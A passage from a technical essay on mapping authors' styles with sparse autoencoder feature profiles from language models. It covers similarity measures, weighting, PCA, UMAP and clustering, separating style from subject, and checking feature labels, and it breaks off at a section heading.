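Jaccard similarity can be misleadingly low for texts of unequal length. If a short text has 300 active features and a long one has the same 300 plus 1,200 others, the score is only 0.2. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) defines several alternatives. The overlap coefficient divides the number of shared features by the smaller of the two counts, which gives 1 here. The simple matching coefficient also counts features that both texts lack as matches. With a dictionary of 65,536 features, it gives 0.98, but it would give 0.97 even if the two texts shared no active features. The phi coefficient,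 a correlation between two yes/no lists, gives 0.44. Li and colleagues used these measures to group features that occur in the same stretches of text, and the groups from phi agreed best with the features' directions in the model. They did not compare texts, so phi may not be best for a map of authors.

### Centring, rarity weighting and scaling

Features that are active in almost every text can make all profiles look alike. Suppose the example had a fifth feature, for ordinary punctuation, with a value of 10 in all four texts. The cosine would rise from 0.8 to 0.97 for texts on the same subject, from 0.2 to 0.87 for texts by the same author, and from 0 to 0.83 for texts that share neither.

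Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, measured this effect on real profiles. They matched items across two different systems, such as one mathematical statement in two proof languages, by mean-pooling the SAE features of Gemma 2 9B and ranking the candidates by cosine. A cosine is a sum with one term per feature, so they could calculate how much each feature contributed. Features active on more than 1 percent of tokens in general text contributed 56 to 91 percent of the cosine, depending on the task. One feature, labeled "mathematical or programming notation", was among the five largest contributors in 99 percent of the matches they examined.

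Their remedy comes from text search. They multiply each feature by its inverse document frequency:

idfᵢ = log(N / (1 + nᵢ)), or 0 if this is negative

where N is the number of items and nᵢ is the number in which feature i is active. The common features' share of the cosine fell to between 0 and 6 percent. When the system had to match the Chinese term for "fee" with the English "fee for conference", averaged dense activations ranked the right answer 13th and the unweighted profiles ranked it 40th. The weighted profiles ranked it first, with 88 percent of the cosine coming from a feature for fees and payments. Across 18 comparisons, the unweighted profiles did worse than dense activations in 15. With weighting, they did better on every task. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) gives a similar example from text search, in which a feature for definitions had the highest value for a passage about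 prices in the 1960s until the weighting brought up one for financial benchmarks of that period.

Rarity weighting is probably a poor choice for comparing authors, though. Yang and colleagues were looking for items with the same content, which depends on rare features, whereas stylometry has had its best results with the most common words. If author A uses three times as many semicolons as author B but both use some in every text, inverse document frequency gives the semicolon feature a weight of zero. Long passages make this worse, because most features are active at least once in them.

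Centring is a gentler method that subtracts each feature's average over all texts. A feature with the same value everywhere becomes zero, and one that varies keeps its variation. In the example, the average profile is (2, 2, 1, 1), and A-garden becomes (2, −2, 1, −1). The cosine is now 0.6 for two texts on the same subject, −0.6 for two by the same author and −1 for two that share neither. Centring leaves Euclidean distances unchanged because it shifts every profile by the same vector. Centred cosines, however, depend on the collection. Adding a hundred law texts would shift the average and change the cosine between any two of the original four texts.

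Scaling means dividing each centred feature by its standard deviation, so that all features vary equally. Burrows's Delta does this to word counts. In the example, every entry becomes 1 or −1, and a shared author counts as much as a shared subject. In a large SAE dictionary, however, a feature may be active in just one of 1,000 passages. Scaling then puts that passage 31.6 standard deviations above the feature's average, however weak the activation was. Delta avoids this problem because it uses only common words. For profiles, the analyst can first drop features that are active in very few passages. A milder treatment is to replace each value v by log(1 + v), which reduces large values more than small ones. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) does this when it compares SAE features across classes of sentences.

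### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the profiles vary most. After centring the profiles, we compute the covariance matrix, which contains each feature's variance and shows which features rise and fall together. In the example, plants and legal terms each have a variance of 4, while long clauses and direct address each have a variance of 1. The covariance between plants and legal terms is −4, because one is always high when the other is low. For long clauses and direct address it is −1. All other covariances are 0, since each author covers both subjects equally.

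The third step is to find the eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions that the matrix only stretches or shrinks. The amount of stretching, the eigenvalue, is the variance of the profiles along that direction. The two largest here are:

v₁ = (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2, with variance 8

v₂ = (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2, with variance 2

The total variance is 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10. The first component, which contrasts plants with legal terms, accounts for 80 percent of it, and the second, which contrasts the two authors' habits, accounts for 20 percent. Finally, multiplying each centred profile by v₁ and v₂ gives its position on the map. A-garden is at (2.83, 1.41), A-law at (−2.83, 1.41), B-garden at (2.83, −1.41) and B-law at (−2.83, −1.41). The four texts form a rectangle twice as wide as it is high. The two components account for all the variance in this example, but a map of real profiles usually leaves much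 of it out.

Anyone looking at this map would say that the texts differ mainly in subject. But that conclusion depends on how the analyst prepared the profiles:

| Preparation | Variance from subject | Variance from author |
|---|---|---|
| Centring only | 80% | 20% |
| log(1 + v), then centring | 68% | 32% |
| Equal variance for every feature | 50% | 50% |
| Equal variance, with a second plant feature | 60% | 40% |
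| Equal variance, with a second long-clause feature | 40% | 60% |

When the two components tie at 50 percent, there is no main axis. *Seven confluence principles*, a statistical study of atomic charges, gives the general rule that when eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of their axes is equally good. The software could return one axis running from A-garden to B-law and another from A-law to B-garden, and neither would represent subject alone or author alone. Exact ties are rare in real data, but when two components are nearly tied, adding a few texts can rotate or swap them.

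The last two rows of the table show that equal scaling isn't neutral either. Each feature counts equally, so the result depends on how many features the SAE has for each trait. An SAE with forty features for plants and two for sentence length will produce a map organized by subject. Anyone who claims that tone, or subject, is "the main axis" along which authors differ therefore needs to report the scaling and dictionary they used.

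The first component can also represent something trivial. Li and colleagues looked for parallel pairs, such as Austria and Vienna or Switzerland and Bern, among the directions of Gemma 2 2B's SAE features and at first found mostly noise. When they examined the model's own activations, they found that the first component in the earliest layer represented word length, separating long words such as "Switzerland" from short ones. They removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, which uses known groups to find directions that vary more between the groups than within them, and the parallels became much clearer. Passage length could easily determine the first axis of a map of authors in the same way, so it is worth correlating each axis with such quantities before naming it. *Falsehood and Impossibility*, for example, correlates the first component with the length of the activation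 vectors, then repeats the analysis with all vectors scaled to the same length.

### Multidimensional scaling, UMAP and clusters

Principal component analysis takes the profiles as input. Multidimensional scaling needs only a table of distances, so it also works with Jaccard similarity. According to *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data*, the method places the points so that their distances on the map are as proportional as possible to the distances in the table. The fit is often imperfect. With one minus the Jaccard similarity as the distance, the four texts are 0.67 apart if they share a subject or an author and 1 apart if they share neither. A square with sides of 0.67 has diagonals of only 0.94, and no arrangement of four points has exactly these distances.

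UMAP, probably the most popular method for large collections, is designed mainly to keep neighbours together, as is an older method, t-SNE. As *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* explains, UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, weights each link, and then searches for a flat layout that reproduces this network as closely as possible. If each of the four texts were linked only to its nearest neighbour, the network would consist of one gardening pair and one law pair. The network wouldn't show that A wrote one text in each pair, so the layout couldn't show it either.

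Biologists disagree about how far to trust such maps. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably causes significant distortion, and that the maps do more harm than good in exploratory work. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that this conclusion rests on inadequate measures of map quality. They accept that UMAP and t-SNE do not preserve distances, but find that the maps still contain information about which cells are neighbours and which belong to the same class.

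The two sides agree that distances on a UMAP plot are unreliable, which is the most important point for a map of authors. If two novelists' passages form separate clusters, the gap between them is a poor guide to how different the novelists are. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists further known faults, including exaggerated differences between clusters and apparent paths between groups that don't exist in the data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) cites experiments with the opposite error, in which t-SNE failed to show clusters that were clearly present. UMAP also involves chance, and *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows two runs with the same data and settings that produced different maps.

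Yan, Liu and colleagues, in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, found these distortions in maps of SAE features. Two features for music albums were nearest neighbours in the original space but not in the UMAP plot. They use Ball Mapper as an alternative. The algorithm picks some points as centres and draws a ball of fixed radius around each, until every point is in at least one ball. It then makes each ball a node in a graph and links two nodes if their balls share a point. Because the algorithm forms the balls in the original space, a link always means that some point is close to both centres in that space. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, UMAP showed two large clusters of features, while Ball Mapper showed several smaller ones.

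Ball Mapper works equally well on texts, but the analyst has to choose the radius. With Euclidean distance and a radius of 3, the four example texts form two unconnected balls, one for each subject. At a radius of 6, a ball around A-garden contains every text except B-law, a ball around B-law contains every text except A-garden, and the two balls are linked. At 6.5, a single ball contains all four. Yan and colleagues choose a starting radius from the distribution of distances, then shrink balls that contain too many points. It seems sensible to try several radii and report only groupings that persist across them.

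Spectral clustering produces a list of groups instead of a map. It treats the similarities as the strengths of links between texts and searches for a division that cuts as little total link strength as possible while keeping the groups reasonably balanced. It computes eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links, then groups the texts by their coordinates in those eigenvectors. With cosine similarity, dividing the example texts by subject cuts two links of 0.2, while dividing them by author cuts two links of 0.8, so the method groups them by subject. With Jaccard similarity, both divisions cut the same amount.

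Jiang and colleagues apply spectral clustering to Jaccard similarities. For film descriptions, their clusters reflected how the descriptions were written, for instance whether they opened by naming the main character, while dense embeddings grouped the films by genre. Yes/no values may have helped, because they stop a few strong subject features from dominating. But Jiang and colleagues changed both the representation and the similarity measure, so it's unclear which made the difference. On Twitter posts with known sentiments and emotions, neither the SAE profiles nor the dense embeddings produced clusters that matched the labels. Jiang and colleagues point out that an SAE with many features for sadness and few for surprise may separate kinds of sadness more than it separates sadness from surprise.

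### How profiles relate to averaged activations

It's natural to ask whether a map of feature profiles could show something that a map of the reader model's ordinary activations would miss. For mean pooling, the SAE's own equations give most of the answer. The decoder reconstructs a token's activation x from its features f, with some error e:

x = W_dec f + b_dec + e

Averaging over all tokens in A's texts gives

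x̄_A = W_dec f̄_A + b_dec + ē_A

where f̄_A is A's mean-pooled profile. The same holds for B, and subtracting one equation from the other removes the constant b_dec:

x̄_A − x̄_B = W_dec(f̄_A − f̄_B) + (ē_A − ē_B)

Apart from the SAE's reconstruction error, the difference between two profiles determines the difference between the averaged activations and expresses it in more coordinates. Errors that vary randomly from token to token mostly cancel in a long text. Errors that recur throughout an author's work do not, and they could matter if, for example, the author writes in a dialect that was rare in the SAE's training data. The averaged activations would then contain a difference that is missing from the profiles.

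The profiles sometimes show differences that the averaged activation hides. If a text alternates between two traits that the model represents by opposite directions, the traits cancel in the averaged activation but appear as two active features in the profile. The derivation also doesn't apply to the maximum or the yes/no rule, since neither is an average.

What changes more substantially is the measure of distance. Writing Δf for the difference between two profiles and wᵢ for the decoder direction of feature i, the squared distance between the reconstructed averages is

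‖W_dec Δf‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ Δfᵢ Δfⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)

Euclidean distance between profiles keeps only the terms where i = j and treats every direction as having length 1, so it ignores any similarity between features. Suppose one text activates a feature for roses and another activates a feature for tulips, both at strength 1, and the two directions have a cosine of 0.9. The reconstructed averages are 0.45 apart, but the profiles are 1.41 apart, the same distance as if the second feature were for tax law.

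*Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) uses SAE features to find topics in document collections. It avoids treating related features as unrelated by multiplying each document's pooled feature counts by the decoder directions before running UMAP and a clustering algorithm. The resulting coordinates no longer have labels, but the method labels each cluster afterwards with its typical features.

Feature labels are the main reason to use profiles. A map of averaged activations would often look much the same, but with profiles the analyst can see which features make up an axis and remove those that describe the subject matter.

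### Axes fixed in advance

The methods so far find their axes in the data. An analyst who already has a contrast in mind, such as formal against informal, can instead define the axis with two sets of texts, one for each side. The simplest way is to subtract one set's average profile from the other's and measure every text along the resulting direction. In the example, A's average is (2, 2, 2, 0) and B's is (2, 2, 0, 2), so the author axis is (0, 0, 2, −2). The subject features cancel because their averages are the same for both authors, however large those averages are.

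They cancel only because both authors wrote about both subjects. If the analyst had only A-garden and B-law, the axis would be (4, −4, 2, −2), which mostly reflects the difference in subject. A-law would then fall on B's side and B-garden on A's.

*Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) uses fixed axes to look for bias in automatic scoring of language learners' speech. It learns a direction for a concept from either the scoring system's dense activations or SAE features. It maps directions learned from SAE features back into activation space so that the same test can measure how both kinds of direction affect the score.

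A fixed axis has a clear meaning from the start, and the main result doesn't depend on the order of the components. But it can't reveal a difference that nobody thought of. It will also separate the two sets of texts that defined it almost automatically, because with tens of thousands of features and a few dozen texts, some direction always separates them. Testing whether the axis generalises therefore requires texts that weren't used to define it.

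### Twelve emotions in Gemma 3 1B

*LLM Emotions*, a small independent project on Google's Gemma 3 1B, used both SAE features and principal components. It started from psychologist James Russell's circumplex model, which places emotions on axes of valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). Gemma wrote two stories for each of twelve emotions without naming the emotion. The project recorded Gemma's activations at layer 13 of 26 for the stories' 14,252 tokens, then used those activations to train an SAE with 2,304 features.

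The paper claims that the SAE found "perfectly disjoint" features for the emotions. For each pair of emotions, the analysis kept only the features that were active in one and not in the other, then computed the cosine between the two emotions on those features, which was exactly 0 for every pair.

This result follows from the definition, because a cosine sums one product per feature and each remaining feature is zero for one of the two emotions, which makes every product zero. The same procedure applied to A-garden and B-garden would drop plants, which both texts share, and leave (2, 0) and (0, 2), with a cosine of 0. Any two texts would give this result, including two by the same author on the same subject. The result doesn't show that an emotion has features of its own, because a feature that is active for sadness and not for calm may well be active for depression.

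A more informative test would count the features active for only one of the twelve emotions, then check whether they are also active in new stories about that emotion. With two stories per emotion, a feature that seems specific to alertness could just as well reflect the setting of one story.

Cosines between the emotions ranged from −0.58 to 0.61 for the dense activations but from 0.95 to 0.99 for the SAE features. The project concludes that the emotions share most of their features, which is probably true. But the two ranges are not directly comparable, because the project centred the dense activations and not the SAE features. The average activation it subtracted had a length of about 6,826, while the twelve emotions lie only about 77 from their common centre. Without centring, the dense cosines would all have been above 0.999, higher than the SAE cosines.

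The principal components are more interesting. The project averaged the dense activations for each emotion and analysed the twelve averages. The first component accounted for 36.0 percent of the variance and the second for 19.3 percent. Twelve centred points have at most eleven components, so an even split would give each about 9 percent, which is close to what the third and fourth received. These are some of the positions:

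| Emotion | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | −66.7 | −12.0 |
| Happy | −45.4 | 2.5 |
| Content | −43.9 | −40.4 |
| Excited | −20.8 | 92.1 |
| Tense | 43.5 | 29.7 |
| Angry | 45.3 | −2.6 |
| Depressed | 54.2 | −33.3 |
| Sad | 58.3 | −16.2 |

The first component separates all the pleasant emotions from all the unpleasant ones, so valence is a fair name for it. Arousal is a less convincing name for the second, because excitement alone accounts for 62 percent of its variance, and anger, a high-arousal emotion in the project's classification, is slightly below the middle. The twelve emotions were chosen to cover Russell's circle evenly, despite the project's claim that its analysis had no psychological assumptions built in. A set of only unpleasant emotions would have had a different first component. The axes were also named by checking which one separated happy from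 sad and which separated excited from calm.

The project also steered the model along both axes while it wrote a neutral story, then measured the cosine between the activations and each axis. For arousal, the cosine fell steadily from −0.02 at the strongest positive setting to −0.31 at the strongest negative one. The valence results were less regular. The weaker positive setting gave 0.01, below the 0.08 without steering, and removing half of the valence component gave 0.73, higher than any attempt to increase valence.

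*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* gives further evidence for the valence axis from two other models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The correlation between the first component and valence peaked at 0.76 and 0.83, close to the 0.81 that an earlier study found for Anthropic's Claude. How well the second component matched arousal depended on which model had written the stories.

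## Separating style from subject matter and naming the differences

In the four-text example, the cosine is 0.8 for two texts on the same subject and 0.2 for two texts by the same author. A map of the raw profiles therefore places the gardening texts together and the law texts together, and a reader could wrongly conclude that A and B write alike. If A wrote only about gardening and B only about law, the map would separate them cleanly even if their styles were identical, and a reader could just as easily conclude that they write differently.

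Subject matter alone can reveal a lot about who wrote a text. In one test from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 read the main text of 34 recent papers on language processing and named at least one author for 76 percent of them. Given only the title and abstract and asked who works on the problem, it named an author for 53 percent. With only five keywords, it named an author for 12 percent. Style doesn't necessarily explain the gap between 53 and 76 percent, since a full paper also contains far more detail about its subject than an abstract.

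### Why whole profiles tend to show the subject

Dense embeddings reflect subject matter far more than style. *STYLEDISTANCE* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports a test that compares one text with two others, one in the same style with different content and one with the same content in a different style. The text in the same style was closer in only 5 percent of cases with RoBERTa, a standard text encoder, and 3 percent with LUAR, an embedding trained to recognise authors. Patel and colleagues trained their own embedding to ignore content, and it reached 29 percent, so content still usually outweighed style.

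*Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (Icard, Zve and colleagues, 2025) compares embeddings of two French literary works. Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style* tells one story about a bus journey in many styles, while Félix Fénéon's *Nouvelles en trois lignes* covers many news events in one style. Fénéon's texts were more spread out than Queneau's in 9 of 12 embedding models in French and 11 of 12 in English translation. However, the team measured the spread after reducing the embeddings with UMAP, which does not preserve distances.

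Girrbach and Akata (2025) also make a theoretical argument, in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, that SAE features are thematic components. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of themes that recur across a collection. Girrbach and Akata assume that a document's embedding is the sum of many small contributions, each along the direction of one theme. Under this and a few other assumptions, finding the most probable mixture of themes means minimising the standard SAE loss. But a "theme" in this derivation is any direction that recurs, so sarcasm or numbered lists would qualify as well as gardening. Their SAEs also process embeddings of whole documents instead of single tokens. Jiang and colleagues' profiles grouped film descriptions by phrasing, which shows that a raw SAE map does not always follow the subject.

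*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a small independent study, helps explain how a profile can contain style features that don't determine its position. It used 688 short texts that express the same content in different forms, such as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". The texts fall into seven categories, including mathematics, Python code and formal English. Like *Untangling an AI model's semantic associations*, the study looked for specialist features, here for each form within a category. Responding to other forms in the same category did not count against a feature, so one that responded to subtraction in any notation could qualify.

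The study then compared the top five specialists for different forms of the same category. Their mean Jaccard similarity was 0.151 in GPT-2 Small and 0.181 in Gemma 2 9B, and about a third of the pairs shared no specialists, so the specialists mostly responded to surface form. Whole profiles, however, were more similar within a category than across categories, even when the forms differed. In GPT-2, texts from the same category in different forms had an average cosine similarity of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for texts from different categories. In Gemma, the figures were 0.83 and 0.70.

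Invented numbers can show how both results can hold. Suppose a formula and its prose version share 100 features for their meaning, each with a value of 2. Each text also has five features for its own notation, each with a value of 4. The two texts share no specialised features, but their cosine is 400/480, or 0.83. Two formulas about different things share only the five notation features, so their cosine is 80/480, or 0.17. The most specialised features probably tend to reflect form because an integral sign or an emoji rarely appears in other categories, while quantity and time come up in many kinds of text.

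The study has some weaknesses. It compares its Jaccard values with 1, the value for perfect meaning detectors, but the value expected by chance is close to 0, because two random lists of five features from a dictionary of 24,576 would almost never overlap. A value of 0.15 therefore suggests that some specialists respond to meaning. Several of the study's categories, such as formal English and social media posts, are more styles than subjects. In Gemma, the clustering by category appeared only at the final layer.

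Karne (2026) varied wording more cleanly in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, comparing which Gemma 3 27B features were active on the last token of 300 sentences and of their paraphrases. Mean Jaccard similarity was 0.63 between an English sentence and its English paraphrase, 0.39 between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, which share only their meaning, and 0.13 between an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one. Most active features therefore stay active when the wording changes within a language, so a map of style has to rely largely on the minority that do not.

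### Matching, rewriting and subtracting

The most reliable remedy is to compare texts with the same content. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, demonstrated this with classifiers that had to tell English Bible translations apart. They varied how much content the translations shared, which they measured as

α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S)

H(S) is the uncertainty about which translation a passage comes from, and I(C; S) is how much that uncertainty falls when one knows which passage it is. Knowing the passage identifies the translation at α = 0, where the translations share no passages, but doesn't help identify it at α = 1, where every passage appears in all of them.

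With two translations, a classifier trained at α = 0 was right 94.9 percent of the time on similar data. On data with fully shared content, its accuracy fell to 55.3 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. A classifier trained at α = 1 scored between 86 and 89 percent on every test set. The first classifier's high score came almost entirely from content, which an ordinary test on similar data would not have revealed. Someone who checks a map by how well it separates authors could easily mistake content for style in the same way.

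Different authors rarely write about exactly the same things, so in practice one matches texts by topic, for example by comparing columnists only on the same election. This excludes most of what each author wrote, and topic categories are coarse. Patel and colleagues show two posts by one author that a dataset paired as being on different topics, though both praise the same Spider-Man game. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) built a model of each author from 50 documents and found that the models performed worse on subreddits (Reddit's topical forums) that were absent from training. The models may therefore have partly learned how a community writes.

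When no texts with matched content exist, rewriting can produce them. Patel and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 pairs of near-exact paraphrases for each of 40 style features, such as active voice, contractions and humor. One sentence in each pair has the feature and the other lacks it or has less of it. Human annotators agreed with the intended labels 92 percent of the time. Subtracting one sentence's profile from the other's would cancel most of the content, so the differences could define a fixed axis for a style feature such as active voice.

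This only covers styles that someone thought to include, and the rewriting model may introduce stylistic patterns of its own. Patel and colleagues also note that traits such as sarcasm are hard to separate from content, which makes exact paraphrases difficult. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) instead trains separate networks for style and content, but this produces a new embedding without the labelled coordinates that make feature profiles useful.

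Subtracting topic averages needs no new texts. For each topic, the analyst averages the profiles of all the texts and subtracts that average from each profile. The two gardening profiles average (4, 0, 1, 1), so A-garden becomes (0, 0, 1, −1) and B-garden becomes (0, 0, −1, 1). The law texts give the same two results, so the cosine is now 1 for texts by the same author and −1 for texts by different authors.

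The method requires topic labels and several authors per topic. If only A writes about gardening, the gardening average is A's average, and subtracting it removes A's style along with the topic. An unequal mix causes a milder version of the same problem. With three gardening texts by A and one by B, the average is closer to A's texts, so they look less distinctive than B's. A regression that estimates the effects of author and topic together can correct for this imbalance if authors and topics overlap enough.

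### Removing features by their labels

Unlike dense embeddings, SAE profiles also let the analyst delete the features whose labels describe the subject. Without the features for plants and legal terms, both of A's texts become (2, 0) and both of B's become (0, 2). The cosine is then 1 for texts by the same author and 0 for texts by different authors.

This works so well because the subject affects only the two deleted features. In real texts it also affects grammar. Suppose legal writing makes everybody's clauses longer and adds 3 to that feature in both law texts. After deleting the subject features, the profiles are:

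| Text | Long clauses | Direct address |
|---|---|---|
| A-garden | 2 | 0 |
| A-law | 5 | 0 |
| B-garden | 0 | 2 |
| B-law | 3 | 2 |

B's law text now has a cosine of 0.83 with each of A's texts but only 0.55 with B's own gardening text. The subject still distorts the map, even though all the remaining features describe style. Subtracting topic averages fixes this because it removes both the vocabulary and the typical clause length of legal writing. Using both methods is therefore better when the collection allows it.

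### The toolkit of Jiang and colleagues

Jiang and colleagues (ICML 2026) built a set of tools based on choosing features by label. They use the max-pooled Llama 3.3 70B profiles described earlier for diffing, finding correlations, clustering and retrieval.

For diffing, they turn each feature into a yes or no for every document and compute

dᵢ = shareᵢ(target set) − the largest shareᵢ in any other set

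where shareᵢ is the proportion of documents in which feature i is active. In the four-text example, the difference between A and B is 1 for long clauses, −1 for direct address and 0 for both subject features, because both authors cover both subjects. With only A-garden and B-law, plants would also score 1. Diffing is therefore as vulnerable to unmatched subjects as a map is. It also misses differences in degree, since a feature that is active in every document of both authors scores 0 even if one of them uses it ten times as often.

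Diffing scored 0.8 in the earlier test with different tones and 0.75, on the same scale, on film descriptions with genre labels. The top feature for romance films, "Will they/won't they writing tropes", counted as related, but the top feature for the "imaginative" tone was about groups gathering to share stories and counted as unrelated.

As a baseline, GPT-5 read both sets of texts directly and described the main difference in a sentence. It scored 0.78 for tones and 0.90 for genres, so SAE features had no accuracy advantage here. But in the team's main application, comparing the answers of AI models, the language-model methods used two to eight times as many tokens as the SAE method, partly because the same SAE profiles can be reused for every new comparison.

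The correlation tool looks for features with unrelated labels that appear in the same documents more often than chance would predict. Jiang and colleagues added ten texts with an artificial correlation, such as discussing the rules of baseball in slang, to 990 ordinary texts. The tool found the planted correlations, while a language model that read the collection found them only in some orderings of the texts. In a comparison of authors, the tool could show where style depends on subject. If an author uses slang only when writing about baseball, the slang is a weak basis for describing the author's general style.

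For clustering, the analyst describes the property of interest in a phrase, and the tool keeps the features whose labels are most similar to that phrase. Jiang and colleagues tested this on 960 synthetic news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, style (factual or narrative) and temporal focus (past, present or future). The selected features separated the paragraphs fairly well by each of these properties. Dense embeddings and embeddings that accept an instruction about what to compare both grouped the paragraphs by topic.

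They also clustered 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems from the dataset GSM8K. Dense embeddings grouped the solutions by content, such as money or travel times, while 500 features related to "step by step reasoning" grouped them by how they were written. One cluster used sequence words such as "First" and "Then", another used connectors such as "so" and "since", and the third gave direct calculations. To check these clusters, they had a language model assign each solution to one of the three using only the cluster descriptions. Its assignments matched the original clusters for 75, 55 and 73 percent of their solutions, compared with about 33 percent for guessing.

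The results for film descriptions were less convincing. When the team clustered the descriptions by how the characters are described, agreement for the five clusters ranged from 17 to 71 percent, where guessing would give 20 percent. The clusters based on all features reflected phrasing, but their quality is uncertain because the paper prints agreement figures for them that are identical to those for the dense embeddings, presumably by mistake.

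Retrieval means ranking texts by a property such as "the model's response is repetitive". For that query, a dense embedding returned texts about repetition, while the SAE features returned repetitive texts. Jiang and colleagues tested 30 to 50 such queries on each of six collections of 10,000 texts. The table gives the mean average precision, which is 1 if every matching text ranks above all non-matching texts. To help the dense embedding, a language model wrote example phrases for each query.

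| Collection | Dense embedding | SAE features | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chat responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile (mixed web text) | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

Combining the two rankings gave the best result on every collection except reasoning traces, so the methods seem to find partly different texts. That is a good reason to draw a dense map and an SAE map side by side.

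Jiang and colleagues acknowledge several limits. SAE profiles take more compute to produce than dense embeddings, and SAEs are not trained to represent similarity. SAEs also suffer from feature absorption, in which a feature fails to activate on some clear cases of its concept. The results depend on which features the SAE learned. When the team repeated the correlation test with a 16,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they found none of the planted correlations. One of these correlations involved Croatian texts, and that SAE had no feature with "Croatian" or "Slavic" in its label.

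### Naming an axis or a cluster

To name an axis from principal component analysis, the analyst usually reads the labels of the features with the largest positive and negative weights, then the texts at either end. A useful check is to add up the squared weights of those features, which shows how much of the axis they account for. The squared weights of all the features add up to 1, so if the squares of the top ten add up to 0.08, the name describes only 8 percent of the axis.

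To name the clusters, Jiang and colleagues compare the texts inside each one with those outside it. They then give a language model the five features that differ most and the five most central texts for every cluster, all at once. They require each name to be different, which helps readers but can exaggerate the contrast between similar clusters. The model may also answer "UNCLEAR", so that it doesn't have to invent a theme.

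The name given to a difference can only be as accurate as the feature labels behind it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature with an existing label of third-person singular verbs that was actually active on the word "Hates" in film titles. On a map of journalists, that label could make a film critic appear to have a grammatical habit. A filter that deletes subject features would also keep the feature, because its label describes grammar. Another feature was labeled as web development in general, but it responded to the programming language Dart.

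Labels can also be right for some texts and wrong for others. Karne studied features that had content labels and were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. These features were inactive on the Serbian version up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase. They were also inactive on Serbian in Cyrillic script up to 1.35 times as often as on the same Serbian in Latin script. The labels contained no sign of these gaps. Dialect or old spelling might cause similar gaps in a comparison of authors, though Karne did not test that.

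A common way to check a label, described in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, is to have a language model read only the label and predict which tokens of a new text will activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* does the reverse, generating texts that fit the label and checking whether they activate the feature. The texts generated for the label about verbs did not. *DECODE* (2026) warns that no feature comes with a correct explanation to compare against, and that different measures can give conflicting results for the same label. Some features activate on such varied examples that no good label exists, and these are best dropped.

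The most useful step for a map of authors is to relabel the important features using the texts under study. Jiang and colleagues repeat their labelling procedure with active and inactive examples from those texts, marking the active tokens. They prompt the labelling model to look at the words before each marked token, because a feature may respond to a whole phrase but activate only at its end. Relabelling with chat and web texts improved retrieval on similar collections.

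In one analysis, Jiang and colleagues took the examples that activated a feature from one AI model's answers and the examples that didn't from another's. The labelling model could then describe any difference between the two AI models, even one the feature didn't respond to. In a comparison of human authors, each kind of example should come from both authors, preferably from texts on the same subjects.

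The last check tests the claimed difference itself. Jiang and colleagues turn the relabelled features into at most ten statements, for example that a text asks for more context. A judge model then reads each text, without information about its source, and decides whether each statement applies. Because the judge reads the texts directly instead of relying on feature activations, a wrong label does less harm. The labels and judgments can still share errors, since Gemini 2.5 Flash did most of the labelling and the judging.

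Jiang and colleagues accept a difference as valid if the judge finds the property at least one percentage point more often in one set than in the other. This threshold is lenient, because with 1,000 independent texts per set and a property that half of them have, chance alone produces differences of about 2 points. A comparison of two authors needs a stricter threshold, and a person should read some of the judge's decisions.

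### When the subject is part of the author's manner

A text's subject, which all of these remedies try to remove, can be evidence about its author. *From Small to Large Language Models* (2025) ran a topic model on the *Federalist* papers and found that the mix of topics in the disputed papers resembled Madison's, consistent with the conclusion Mosteller and Wallace drew from function words. It also cautions that topics alone may not settle the authorship. An essay's place in the series helps determine its subject, whoever wrote it.

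*One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) describes it as an open question whether style and content can be separated at all. Metaphor shows the difficulty. Suppose A often compares contracts to hedges and lawsuits to weeds. The plants feature would then be active in A's legal writing because of A's style. Deleting the feature because of its label would remove one of A's most distinctive traits. Subtracting topic averages would keep it, since other authors rarely mention plants when writing about law.

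Whether to keep subject features depends on the question. Someone trying to identify the writer of an anonymous letter can reasonably use every clue, including the subject, but should expect the result to fail if the writer changes subject. A description of an author's style should use traits that persist across subjects. Drawing the map with and without subject features shows how much of the separation between two authors depends on what they write about.

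An author with only one subject can usefully be compared only with other people who wrote about it. For Melville, that would mean other novelists of the sea.

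## Testing whether a map is real, stable and used by the model

A map may separate A's texts from B's by chance, even after the analyst has matched their subjects. The separation could also be real but just as visible in simple word counts, or it could disappear with a different SAE. If the analyst rules out all three problems, the reader model still may not use the difference when it predicts text.

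### Separation by chance

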